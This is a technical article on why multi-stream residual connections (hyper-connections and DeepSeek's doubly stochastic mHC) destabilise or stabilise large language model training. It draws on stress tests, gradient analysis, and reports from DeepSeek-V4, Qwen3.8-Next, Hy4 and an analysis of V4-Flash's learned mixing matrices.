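The method goes back to *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which raised the learning rate in small models to reproduce two problems known from very large ones. In one, the scores that attention uses to weigh tokens grow until each token attends to a single other token. In the other, the scores for possible next tokens drift to extreme values, which happened even in a model with 2.4 million parameters. The remedies developers had used in large models also worked in the small ones, which suggests the underlying problems were the same.

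Wortsman and colleagues also predicted that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would diverge at a learning rate of 0.01. Every model whose largest attention score passed 10,000 had diverged, and the trend across model sizes implied that this one would pass that level. The model diverged when they trained it at that rate.

A higher learning rate can destabilise training by making each step overshoot. In a simple case, where the loss has a valley with curvature λ, a step of plain gradient descent at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. The distance therefore grows when η exceeds 2/λ. If λ is 10, a rate of 0.05 halves the distance, but a rate of 0.25 multiplies it by −1.5, so each step lands on the opposite side and farther from the bottom.

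Without a remedy for the attention problem, Wortsman and colleagues' larger models diverged at lower learning rates. Sensitivity to the learning rate also rose faster with depth than with width. Training a small model at a higher learning rate therefore brings it closer to the conditions of a large, deep one.

A stress test at a high learning rate may not produce the same failure as a large run. Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence, not sudden loss spikes. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists as an open problem whether the spikes in large runs come from crossing a stability threshold or from something else.

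Small design choices can also affect which instability appears. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, found that fast spikes mostly disappeared when the normalisation steps had learned scales, but long runs at high learning rates could still fail after a long stretch of healthy training. In a 28-million-parameter model, the scores for next tokens grew at both high and low numerical precision, but training broke down only at low precision, once rounding errors became large. A high gain in hyper-connections might likewise cause instability only when combined with a second factor.

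### A 230-billion-parameter model at ten times the usual rate

Zhang and colleagues built their stress test around a mixture-of-experts model with more than twice as many sublayers as DeepSeek's:

| Setting | Stress test |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | 230 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 6 billion |
| Depth | 64 blocks, or 128 sublayers |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0062, ten times the reference rate |
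| Warm-up | 4,000 steps |
| Length | 28,000 steps, at the peak rate after warm-up |
| Optimiser | Muon |
| Gradient clipping | At a norm of 1.0 |

Tests at deliberately high learning rates compared mHC with identity hyper-connections and SimpleHC. The mHC model's loss spiked, and its gradient norm spiked to about 1.9 million. Its sublayer outputs also grew, especially in the feed-forward sublayers. The other two models, which have no mixing, kept bounded gradient norms and showed no comparable growth in sublayer outputs.

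The loss spikes occurred even though gradient clipping was active throughout. Clipping would have divided every component of the largest gradient by about 1.9 million. If a few sublayers supplied nearly all of that gradient, the rest of the network would have learned almost nothing from that step.

### An outlier from a feed-forward sublayer

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues recorded individual events inside the mHC model. In one, a feed-forward sublayer near the bottom of the network received an input with a root mean square (a measure of the typical size of its entries) of 0.294. Its output had a root mean square of about 23,100, roughly 79,000 times larger. They measured this output before the write gate spread it over the streams, so the mixing at that sublayer could not have caused the increase.

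Feed-forward outputs can also grow out of control in models without hyper-connections. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), by Yandex's Alice AI Team, describes an 80-billion-parameter model that uses Attention Residuals, in which each sublayer adjusts how much it reads from the outputs of earlier ones. At the learning rate indicated by the team's scaling experiments, the outputs of the mixture-of-experts sublayers grew unstably. The team added a penalty on those outputs to stabilise training.

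However, the captured outlier does not rule out the mixing matrices as a cause. Identity hyper-connections had the same kind of feed-forward sublayers and the same learning rate, but their outputs did not grow in this way. Mixing may have contributed earlier in training by sending abnormal gradients to the feed-forward weights. The difference could also be due to chance, since Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs.

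### When 20 rounds are not enough

The second problem was that 20 rounds of Sinkhorn–Knopp iteration did not always produce a doubly stochastic matrix. In one captured case, the rows still summed to 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Mixing with this matrix raised the root mean square of a token's streams by 38%, from 54,200 to 75,000.

The four row sums add up to 4, as they would if every column summed to 1 and all the error were in the rows. DeepSeek's normalization order leaves the error in the columns, so Zhang and colleagues' code probably uses the opposite order. A non-negative matrix with column sums of 1 and a largest row sum of 2 can increase the combined length of the streams by a factor of at most √2, or about 41%, and the captured increase was close to that maximum.

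A hypothetical matrix with the same row sums shows how the iteration can get stuck:

| Stage | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columns normalised | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | Rows sum to 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Rows normalised | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | Columns sum to 0.5, 0.5, 1, 2 |

Normalising the columns again restores the first matrix, so the iteration alternates between the two forever. The first new stream receives all of two old streams, while the third and fourth share one.

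The real iteration starts with exponentials, which are never exactly zero, so it can eventually escape, but it may need many rounds. In this example, a tiny entry in row 3, column 1 grows fourfold per round. If it starts at 10⁻¹⁵, it is only about 0.001 after 20 rounds.

An entry that small requires an input about 35 below the input that produced an entry of 1. Yang and Gao's small models, trained at ordinary learning rates, often had inputs spread nearly this far apart.

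Even so, failed iterations cannot explain outliers in the tens of thousands. The columns of a product of such matrices also sum to 1, so the product can at most double the combined length of four streams, however many sublayers there are. The feed-forward sublayer had already enlarged its input by a factor of many thousands, and the failed iteration then made the existing outlier somewhat larger.

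### A second path for the gradient

The third part of the diagnosis concerns the backward pass. The mixing matrix H depends on the streams X, so a small change in the streams also changes the matrix. Zhang and colleagues write the mixing step as

Y = H(X) X

If X changes by dX and H changes by dH as a result, the new output is

(H + dH)(X + dX) = HX + H dX + (dH) X + (dH)(dX)

The last term is a product of two tiny changes, so it drops out. Subtracting the original output HX leaves

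dY = H dX + (dH) X

DeepSeek's constraint limits the first term, which describes what happens when the matrix stays fixed. It sets no such limit on the second term, which describes the effect of changing the matrix.

With two streams, a doubly stochastic matrix has rows (1 − p, p) and (p, 1 − p), where p is the share that the streams exchange. The first new stream is x₁ − p(x₁ − x₂), so it changes by

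(1 − p) dx₁ + p dx₂ − (x₁ − x₂) dp

The last term is the second path, and it is zero when the streams are equal. If they differ by 50,000, changing p by only 0.0001 shifts the first stream by 5. A feed-forward outlier written mainly to one stream would create such a difference.

This path becomes strong when the streams differ from one another and training has made the mixing matrix H very sensitive to small relative changes in them. A high learning rate could produce this sensitivity by enlarging the weights that calculate H. Large streams alone do not strengthen the path, because mHC normalises the joined streams before it calculates H. If every stream becomes 1,000 times larger, H stays the same and a given change in X alters H by only a thousandth as much, which cancels the larger X in the second term.

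In one captured spike, the gradient reaching the streams through the calculation of the gates and mixing matrix was about 9.4 times as large as the gradient through the fixed matrix. Zhang and colleagues used the recorded gate values and incoming gradients to bound the contributions of the read and write gates. Both contributions were negligible, so the mixing matrix was the likely source of the larger gradient.

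If seven successive sublayers each enlarged the gradient by a factor of 9.4, they would multiply it by about 6.5 million. But Zhang and colleagues describe only one sublayer with amplification this large, so it is unclear whether several sublayers amplified the gradient together.

The tests also do not show whether the large gradient was a true property of the function or a numerical error in the backward calculation. Li and colleagues proved that, during gradient training, the entries of a mixing matrix respond more and more slowly as the matrix approaches a permutation, such as the identity. This gives some reason to doubt that the exact function is always so sensitive. However, the proof concerns the finished normalisation, so it does not rule out a steep response when the normalisation is still incomplete after 20 rounds. Repeating the captured backward pass at higher precision would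 help settle the question, because a rounding error should shrink.

Fixing the matrix at the identity makes dH zero and removes the second path. Identity hyper-connections still have token-dependent gates, which add gradient paths, yet their training stayed stable, so token-dependent connections do not necessarily destabilize training.

Unconstrained hyper-connections also have a gradient path through the mixing matrix that DeepSeek's backward gain does not include. This path could have contributed to the unsteady gradient norm in DeepSeek's HC run, even if the composite gain was harmless.

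Zhang and colleagues present their findings as potential causes and do not establish which problem came first. Three further runs could help separate these causes. One would limit the feed-forward outputs, as DeepSeek-V4 does. Another would use mHC-lite, whose matrices are exactly doubly stochastic but still depend on the streams. A third would calculate the mixing matrix as usual but treat it as a constant in the backward pass. If the spikes disappeared only in the third run, the second gradient path would be the most likely cause.

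### Qwen's test of the optimiser and the gate

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports a milder test of a 28-block, 25-billion-parameter model. The Qwen Team trained it at two and four times the optimal learning rate and held the rate constant, because large production runs spend a long time at their peak rate. The developers of *K2-Horizon* suspect that a long phase at a constant rate also caused loss spikes in their models.

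The Qwen Team counted a spike at every step where the loss exceeded its recent median by more than 0.1:

| Structure and optimiser | Spikes per 10,000 steps at twice the optimal rate | Spikes per 10,000 steps at four times the optimal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 structure, AdamW | 4.3 | 183 |
| Qwen3.5 structure, Muon | 0.2 | Not stated |
| Gated residual, Muon | 0.2 | 0 |

Doubling the learning rate made spikes about 43 times as frequent in the AdamW model. If halving it from twice the optimum to the optimum reduced their frequency by the same factor, the model would spike only about once in 100,000 steps. This is a rough extrapolation, but comparing designs by such rare events would take extremely long runs, which is why stress tests are useful.

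Most of the improvement came from Muon, an optimiser that adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that it has roughly the same strength in every direction, which stops a few directions from dominating. At four times the optimal learning rate, the AdamW model's gradient norm exceeded the clipping threshold of 0.5 on 213 of 19,932 steps. Neither Muon model exceeded it, with or without the gated residual.

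To isolate the effect of a learned gate, the Qwen Team ran another pair of models at three times the optimal learning rate. Both used AdamW and had the same structure and data order, but only one had the gate, which rescaled each number after normalisation. The gate reduced spikes from 32.0 to 3.2 per 10,000 steps and threshold crossings from 256 to 20. It also made the largest activations smaller. The Qwen Team suggests that a network needs some way to rescale its signals at high learning rates, and that without a gate it does so by growing a few extreme activations, which make it fragile.

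The test also shows that large gradients and activations are not always a sign of instability. At twice the optimal rate, the Muon models had a higher median gradient norm and larger peak activations than the AdamW model, but far fewer spikes. K2-Horizon's developers likewise found that the gradient norm gave little warning of a spike.

The gated residual had no spikes in the stress test, which shows that several streams can remain stable at a very high learning rate without mixing. This does not establish that removing the mixing helped, because the Qwen Team did not include HC or mHC in the test, and the comparison that isolated the gate did not vary the mixing.

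### Testing unconstrained hyper-connections

Zhang and colleagues did not include unconstrained hyper-connections in their stress test either. The test can therefore show weaknesses in mHC, DeepSeek's remedy, but it cannot reproduce the original failure. It also combines unusual depth, many experts and very large updates, so it does not show which of these made mHC fail. The result does not mean that mHC is likely to fail at ordinary learning rates, where DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter model trained stably.

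Tests of small models at ordinary learning rates provide more direct evidence about the unconstrained design. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* reports that the gradient norm of an HC model fluctuated severely, while those of mHC and three other constrained versions stayed low and steady.

Yang and Gao also included HC in their experiments and found larger, less steady gradients than with mHC. Their validation losses suggest that the problem became more costly in the deepest model:

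| Model | Dataset | Ordinary residual | HC | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers | OpenWebText | 3.562 | 3.471 | 3.469 |
| 6 layers | FineWeb-Edu | 3.536 | 3.473 | 3.473 |
| 12 layers | OpenWebText | 3.336 | 3.264 | 3.259 |
| 12 layers | FineWeb-Edu | 3.321 | 3.273 | 3.243 |
| 24 layers | OpenWebText | 3.242 | 3.248 | 3.198 |
| 24 layers | FineWeb-Edu | 3.240 | 3.244 | 3.204 |

HC clearly beat ordinary residual connections in the two smaller models but did slightly worse than them in the 24-layer model, where mHC kept its advantage. All of these runs used gradient clipping, which did not preserve HC's benefit at 24 layers. The result fits DeepSeek's claim that unconstrained mixing becomes riskier with depth, although the models also differed in width and learning rate. It is harder to reconcile with ByteDance's success with HC at 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, so details of the implementation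 or training settings may matter too.

The 24-layer model is small enough to make a stress test that includes HC practical. Researchers could train it at several learning rates with ordinary residual connections, HC, mHC and identity hyper-connections, and check whether HC consistently failed first and whether its composite gain rose before each failure.

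## What large released models report

At least three companies have released very large models with several parallel residual streams, and none of these models uses unconstrained mixing. DeepSeek makes its mixing matrices approximately doubly stochastic. Alibaba's Qwen Team and Tencent leave the mixing out. These four models all have four streams:

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Mixing |
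|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | Approximately doubly stochastic |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Approximately doubly stochastic |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion, plus 51 billion in lookup tables | 6 billion | None |
| Hy4 preview | 770 billion | 49 billion | None |

DeepSeek has since kept the mixing in a newer model, V4.1-Flash, whose model card lists a variant called Single-Pass mHC. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, explains that each sublayer in this variant calculates the read weights for the next one, so a chip can update and read the streams in a single pass through memory. Zhang and colleagues report that GLM-5, another large Chinese model, also uses a hyper-connection design, but they do not specify which one.

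### DeepSeek's statement about unconstrained mixing

In June 2026, about six months after *mHC*, DeepSeek described its new models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). One sentence in the section on residual connections says that training with the original, unconstrained hyper-connections will "frequently exhibit numerical instability when stacking multiple layers".

This goes further than the earlier paper, which showed one unstable run. "Frequently" implies that DeepSeek saw the problem several times, and the reference to stacking layers suggests that depth is the cause. The statement is useful because the team has a lot of experience with the design, but it adds no data that outsiders can check. DeepSeek does not say how many runs were unstable, how deep the models were or what learning rates it used, and it shows no loss curves for those runs. "Numerical instability" could also mean anything from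 a noisy gradient to a failed run.

DeepSeek had good reason to be cautious about unconstrained matrices at this size. V4-Flash has 43 blocks, or 86 sublayers, and V4-Pro has 61 blocks, or 122 sublayers. If unconstrained matrices amplified signals at the same average rate as in the 27-billion-parameter model, about 1.143 per sublayer, the total gain would be about 96,000 in Flash and 12 million in Pro. That rate might not hold in a deeper model, but a company is unlikely to risk a training run on more than 30 trillion tokens to test it.

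### Loss spikes that mHC did not prevent

Both V4 models used mHC throughout training, with 20 Sinkhorn–Knopp iterations, and both had stability problems. When the loss spiked, DeepSeek could return to an earlier checkpoint, but the spikes came back. The team found that the spikes consistently occurred with outliers (extreme values) in the mixture-of-experts layers, and that routing tokens to experts seemed to make the outliers worse.

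DeepSeek used two remedies. One limits values inside the feed-forward sublayers. Each expert calculates two vectors from its input, g and u, and combines them as

output = W (SiLU(g) ⊙ u)

Here ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, W is a learned matrix, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. If an unusual token makes both g and u ten times larger, their product can grow a hundredfold. DeepSeek clamped the entries of u between −10 and 10 and capped those of g at 10, so no product could exceed about 100. The clamp does not strictly limit the output, because W can still enlarge the result.

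The other remedy, Anticipatory Routing, uses slightly older parameters to choose the experts while the current parameters process the tokens. Normally, the same up-to-date parameters do both. To avoid loading two sets of parameters, DeepSeek fetched each batch early, chose its experts in advance and stored the choices. This added about 20% to the training time while it was active, so the system switched it on automatically only when the loss spiked. The system rolled training back a short way, used Anticipatory Routing for a while, and then returned to normal training.

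DeepSeek reports that both remedies worked but does not establish why. The second, choosing experts with older parameters, may work by slowing a feedback loop in which an outlier changes which experts process a token, and those experts then learn from the outlier and produce larger outliers.

The constraint on the mixing matrices could not have prevented these outliers, because they arise inside a sublayer. A feed-forward sublayer can write an extreme value to a stream with a weight of up to 2. Doubly stochastic mixing then preserves the sum of the streams, so it does not reduce the value's total contribution. Zhang and colleagues, who found a similar outlier in their stress test, suggest that the clamp may be there to limit outliers before they reach the streams.

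It is less clear whether mixing contributed indirectly to the V4 spikes, as it may have in the stress test. A V4 run with identity mixing would have shown whether the spikes occur without mixing, but DeepSeek does not report one.

V4's eventual stability is weak evidence for mHC in particular, because DeepSeek also switched most of the network from AdamW to Muon, the optimiser that greatly reduced spikes in the Qwen Team's stress test, and clamped the feed-forward values throughout. The V4 runs do show that mHC, combined with other safeguards, can work in models with up to 122 sublayers over hundreds of thousands of training steps.

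### Large models without mixing

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports that the full training of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had no loss spikes or abnormal changes in the gradient norm, and that the Qwen Team did not need to clamp feed-forward values. The model uses the team's gated residual, which has no mixing.

V4-Pro has about 13 times as many parameters as the Qwen model and uses eight times as many per token. The gated residual also includes the kind of gate that reduced spikes in the team's stress test, and that gate could explain much of the difference. The comparison therefore does not establish that mixing caused V4's spikes or that removing it solved the problem.

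The Qwen Team published a rare comparison at production scale. It trained three models on the same data in the same order, with the same optimiser and learning rates, and compared them over the first 276 billion tokens, slightly more than DeepSeek used for its whole 27-billion-parameter run.

| Model | Median gradient norm | Level exceeded by 0.1% of gradient norms |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Qwen structure with Muon | 0.097 | 0.298 |
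| Same structure with gated residual | 0.053 | 0.071 |
| Full Qwen3.8-Flash-Next design | 0.043 | 0.066 |

Only the model without the gated residual had gradients large enough to be clipped. Adding the gated residual also lowered the loss by 0.026. This is good evidence that a model with several streams can train more steadily than one with ordinary residual connections, but the comparison changes both the number of streams and the gate, and none of the models has a mixing matrix.

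The team also measured the size of the values in the streams, which DeepSeek did not report for its unstable HC model. The largest values were markedly lower with the gated residual at every depth the team checked. The range of values was narrow enough for the model to store its streams as 8-bit numbers with almost no loss of quality, which would be much harder in a network whose streams grew a thousandfold.

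Tencent's Hy4 preview, released on 29 August (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Hy4 Preview*), is the deepest of the four models. Its model card, *Hy4 Preview*, lists 78 blocks, or 156 sublayers, with identity hyper-connections and four streams. In a Hugging Face discussion of the model, the user gl12b writes that the card cites an article titled "Your DeepSeek mHC may not need the 'm'" and adopts its conclusion that identity hyper-connections are better than mHC.

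Hy4 shows that a developer can train a useful model of this depth without mixing, but its release alone doesn't show how smoothly training went. Published models are also a biased sample, because outsiders might never hear about a run with unconstrained mixing at this scale if it failed, or if it worked well but was too slow to be worth continuing. No released model with constrained or absent mixing can show what an unconstrained version would have done with the same data, optimiser and safeguards.

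### How V4-Flash uses its four streams

DeepSeek released V4-Flash's parameters, so other researchers could examine its learned mixing matrices. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues at Huawei (2026) ran 512 passages of 1,024 tokens through the model and recorded the gates and mixing matrices at all 86 sublayers.

To see how widely each sublayer reads and writes, they converted its four gate weights into shares p₁ to p₄ that add up to 1, averaged these shares over each passage and calculated

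effective number of streams = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²)

The measure is 4 when all four streams have equal shares and 1 when one stream has all the weight. Sublayers averaged 2.00 for reading and 1.78 for writing. A value near 2 can come from using two streams equally and ignoring the others, or from relying mostly on one stream, since shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 1.9. The median for writing was 1.54, about what results when one stream receives 80% and the other three split the rest.

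On average, 87% of the tokens in a passage had the same main stream for reading at a given sublayer, and 91% had the same main stream for writing. The main streams changed with depth. With streams and blocks numbered from 0, streams 0 and 1 dominated reading at 32 of the 44 sublayers in blocks 0 to 21, while streams 2 and 3 dominated it at 36 of the 42 sublayers in blocks 22 to 42. At 38% of sublayers, the model read mainly from one stream and wrote mainly to another, so its gates also carried information between streams.

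Smaller models show a different pattern. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* describes a single dominant stream, and Zhao and colleagues note that the models had 120 million and 360 million parameters. The stream collapse paper also found that the problem depends partly on initialisation. Making the streams different at the start reduced the dominance of one stream and improved performance in several versions of mHC.

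V4-Flash's streams also stayed distinct. Their average cosine similarity from block 1 onwards was 0.40, compared with 0.81 in the doubly stochastic model that Guo and colleagues trained from equal averaging. The two models differ in many ways, but V4-Flash's lower similarity shows that DeepSeek's constraint does not force the streams to become nearly alike.

### How much V4-Flash mixes

Zhao and colleagues measured mixing as the average absolute difference between the 16 entries of a mixing matrix and those of the identity matrix. For a doubly stochastic matrix with four streams, twice this number is the average share that each new stream takes from the other three.

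| Part of the network | Average difference from the identity | Average share taken from other streams |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks 0–21 | 0.046 | 9.2% |
| Blocks 22–42 | 0.009 | 1.8% |

The deeper half therefore mixes very little. If every matrix mixed in the average share for its half, spread evenly over the other streams, the first half would shrink differences between the streams to about 0.3% of their original size, and the second would preserve 36% of what remained. The actual mixing is less even, because a few early sublayers do most of it. Some sublayers could also partly swap streams, which moves information without erasing it.

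A small weight can still matter, so the researchers changed the finished model and measured its performance without retraining. They used perplexity on ordinary web text, which is e raised to the power of the loss, and the average score on six benchmarks:

| Change | Rise in perplexity | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.22 |
| Identity mixing in blocks 22–42 | 1.9% | 84.26 |
| Identity mixing in blocks 0–21 | 41.4% | Not stated |
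| Identity mixing everywhere | 42.3% | 80.94 |
| Each early matrix fixed at its average over tokens | 0.2% | 83.98 |
| Only the three largest read weights kept | 2.4% | 83.84 |
| Only the three largest write weights kept | 2.7% | 84.17 |
| Only the two largest read weights kept | 12.1% | 81.30 |
| Only the two largest write weights kept | 14.0% | 77.63 |

Removing the late mixing left the benchmark average unchanged but raised perplexity by 1.9%, so the late matrices clearly have some effect in this model. The rise corresponds to an increase of 0.019 in loss, which is nearly as large as the 0.021 advantage mHC had over ordinary residual connections in DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter test. The two figures come from different models and texts, so they are only roughly comparable.

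The early matrices matter far more. The 41% increase shows that the trained model depends on its early mixing, but not that a new model would need any. V4-Flash's other parameters were trained alongside its matrices and came to rely on them, so removing the matrices afterwards disrupts the whole network. This is consistent with the experiments in which models with identity mixing did as well as mHC, because those models never had mixing matrices and their gates and sublayers could learn to work without them.

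A sublayer that uses "about two" streams still depends on more than two. Keeping only the two largest write weights lowered the model's score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, from 95.75 to 58.15. The Qwen Team's trained models also wrote mostly to two streams, so the team tried letting each sublayer read only the two streams with the highest gate values. Loss and benchmark scores hardly changed during the main phase of training, but the model became clearly worse after the later phase that prepares it for users.

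Zhao and colleagues fixed each early matrix at its average over tokens after training, and this barely hurt performance, so the model gained little from calculating a new matrix for every token. That calculation creates the second gradient path that Zhang and colleagues suspect contributed to mHC's failed stress test. A model trained with fixed early matrices and no late mixing would not have that path and might keep most of the benefit of mixing, but Zhao and colleagues did not train one.

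### Why the late matrices stay near the identity

Mixing may be weak in the deeper half because the model has little use for it there. Alternatively, the Sinkhorn–Knopp procedure may make it hard to learn. Zhao and colleagues show how the second explanation would work. Let J describe how strongly the finished matrix responds to the learned values that go into the procedure, and let g be the gradient with respect to the finished matrix. A small step of plain gradient descent at learning rate η then changes the matrix by about

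−η J Jᵀ g

Because J appears twice, a matrix that becomes ten times less responsive moves a hundred times more slowly in training. When two streams exchange a share p, responsiveness is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 25 times lower at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5. For the same gradient, the matrix would therefore move more than 600 times more slowly at p = 0.01, so a matrix close to the identity could stay there even if more mixing would help.

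Both explanations lead to the same final matrices, so Zhao and colleagues would need checkpoints from throughout training to tell which is right. Unconstrained hyper-connections have no Sinkhorn–Knopp step to hold their matrices near the identity. If that step is what keeps V4-Flash's late matrices in place, unconstrained matrices in the same model could have drifted much further.

Even the modest mixing that V4-Flash learned could cause substantial amplification without the constraint. A doubly stochastic matrix that takes 9.2% from other streams keeps 90.8% of the original stream. An unconstrained matrix could add the same 9.2% while keeping 100% of the original, so its rows would sum to 1.092. If every row summed to 1.092 in the early half of the sublayers and 1.018 in the late half, the gain over all 86 sublayers would be about 100.
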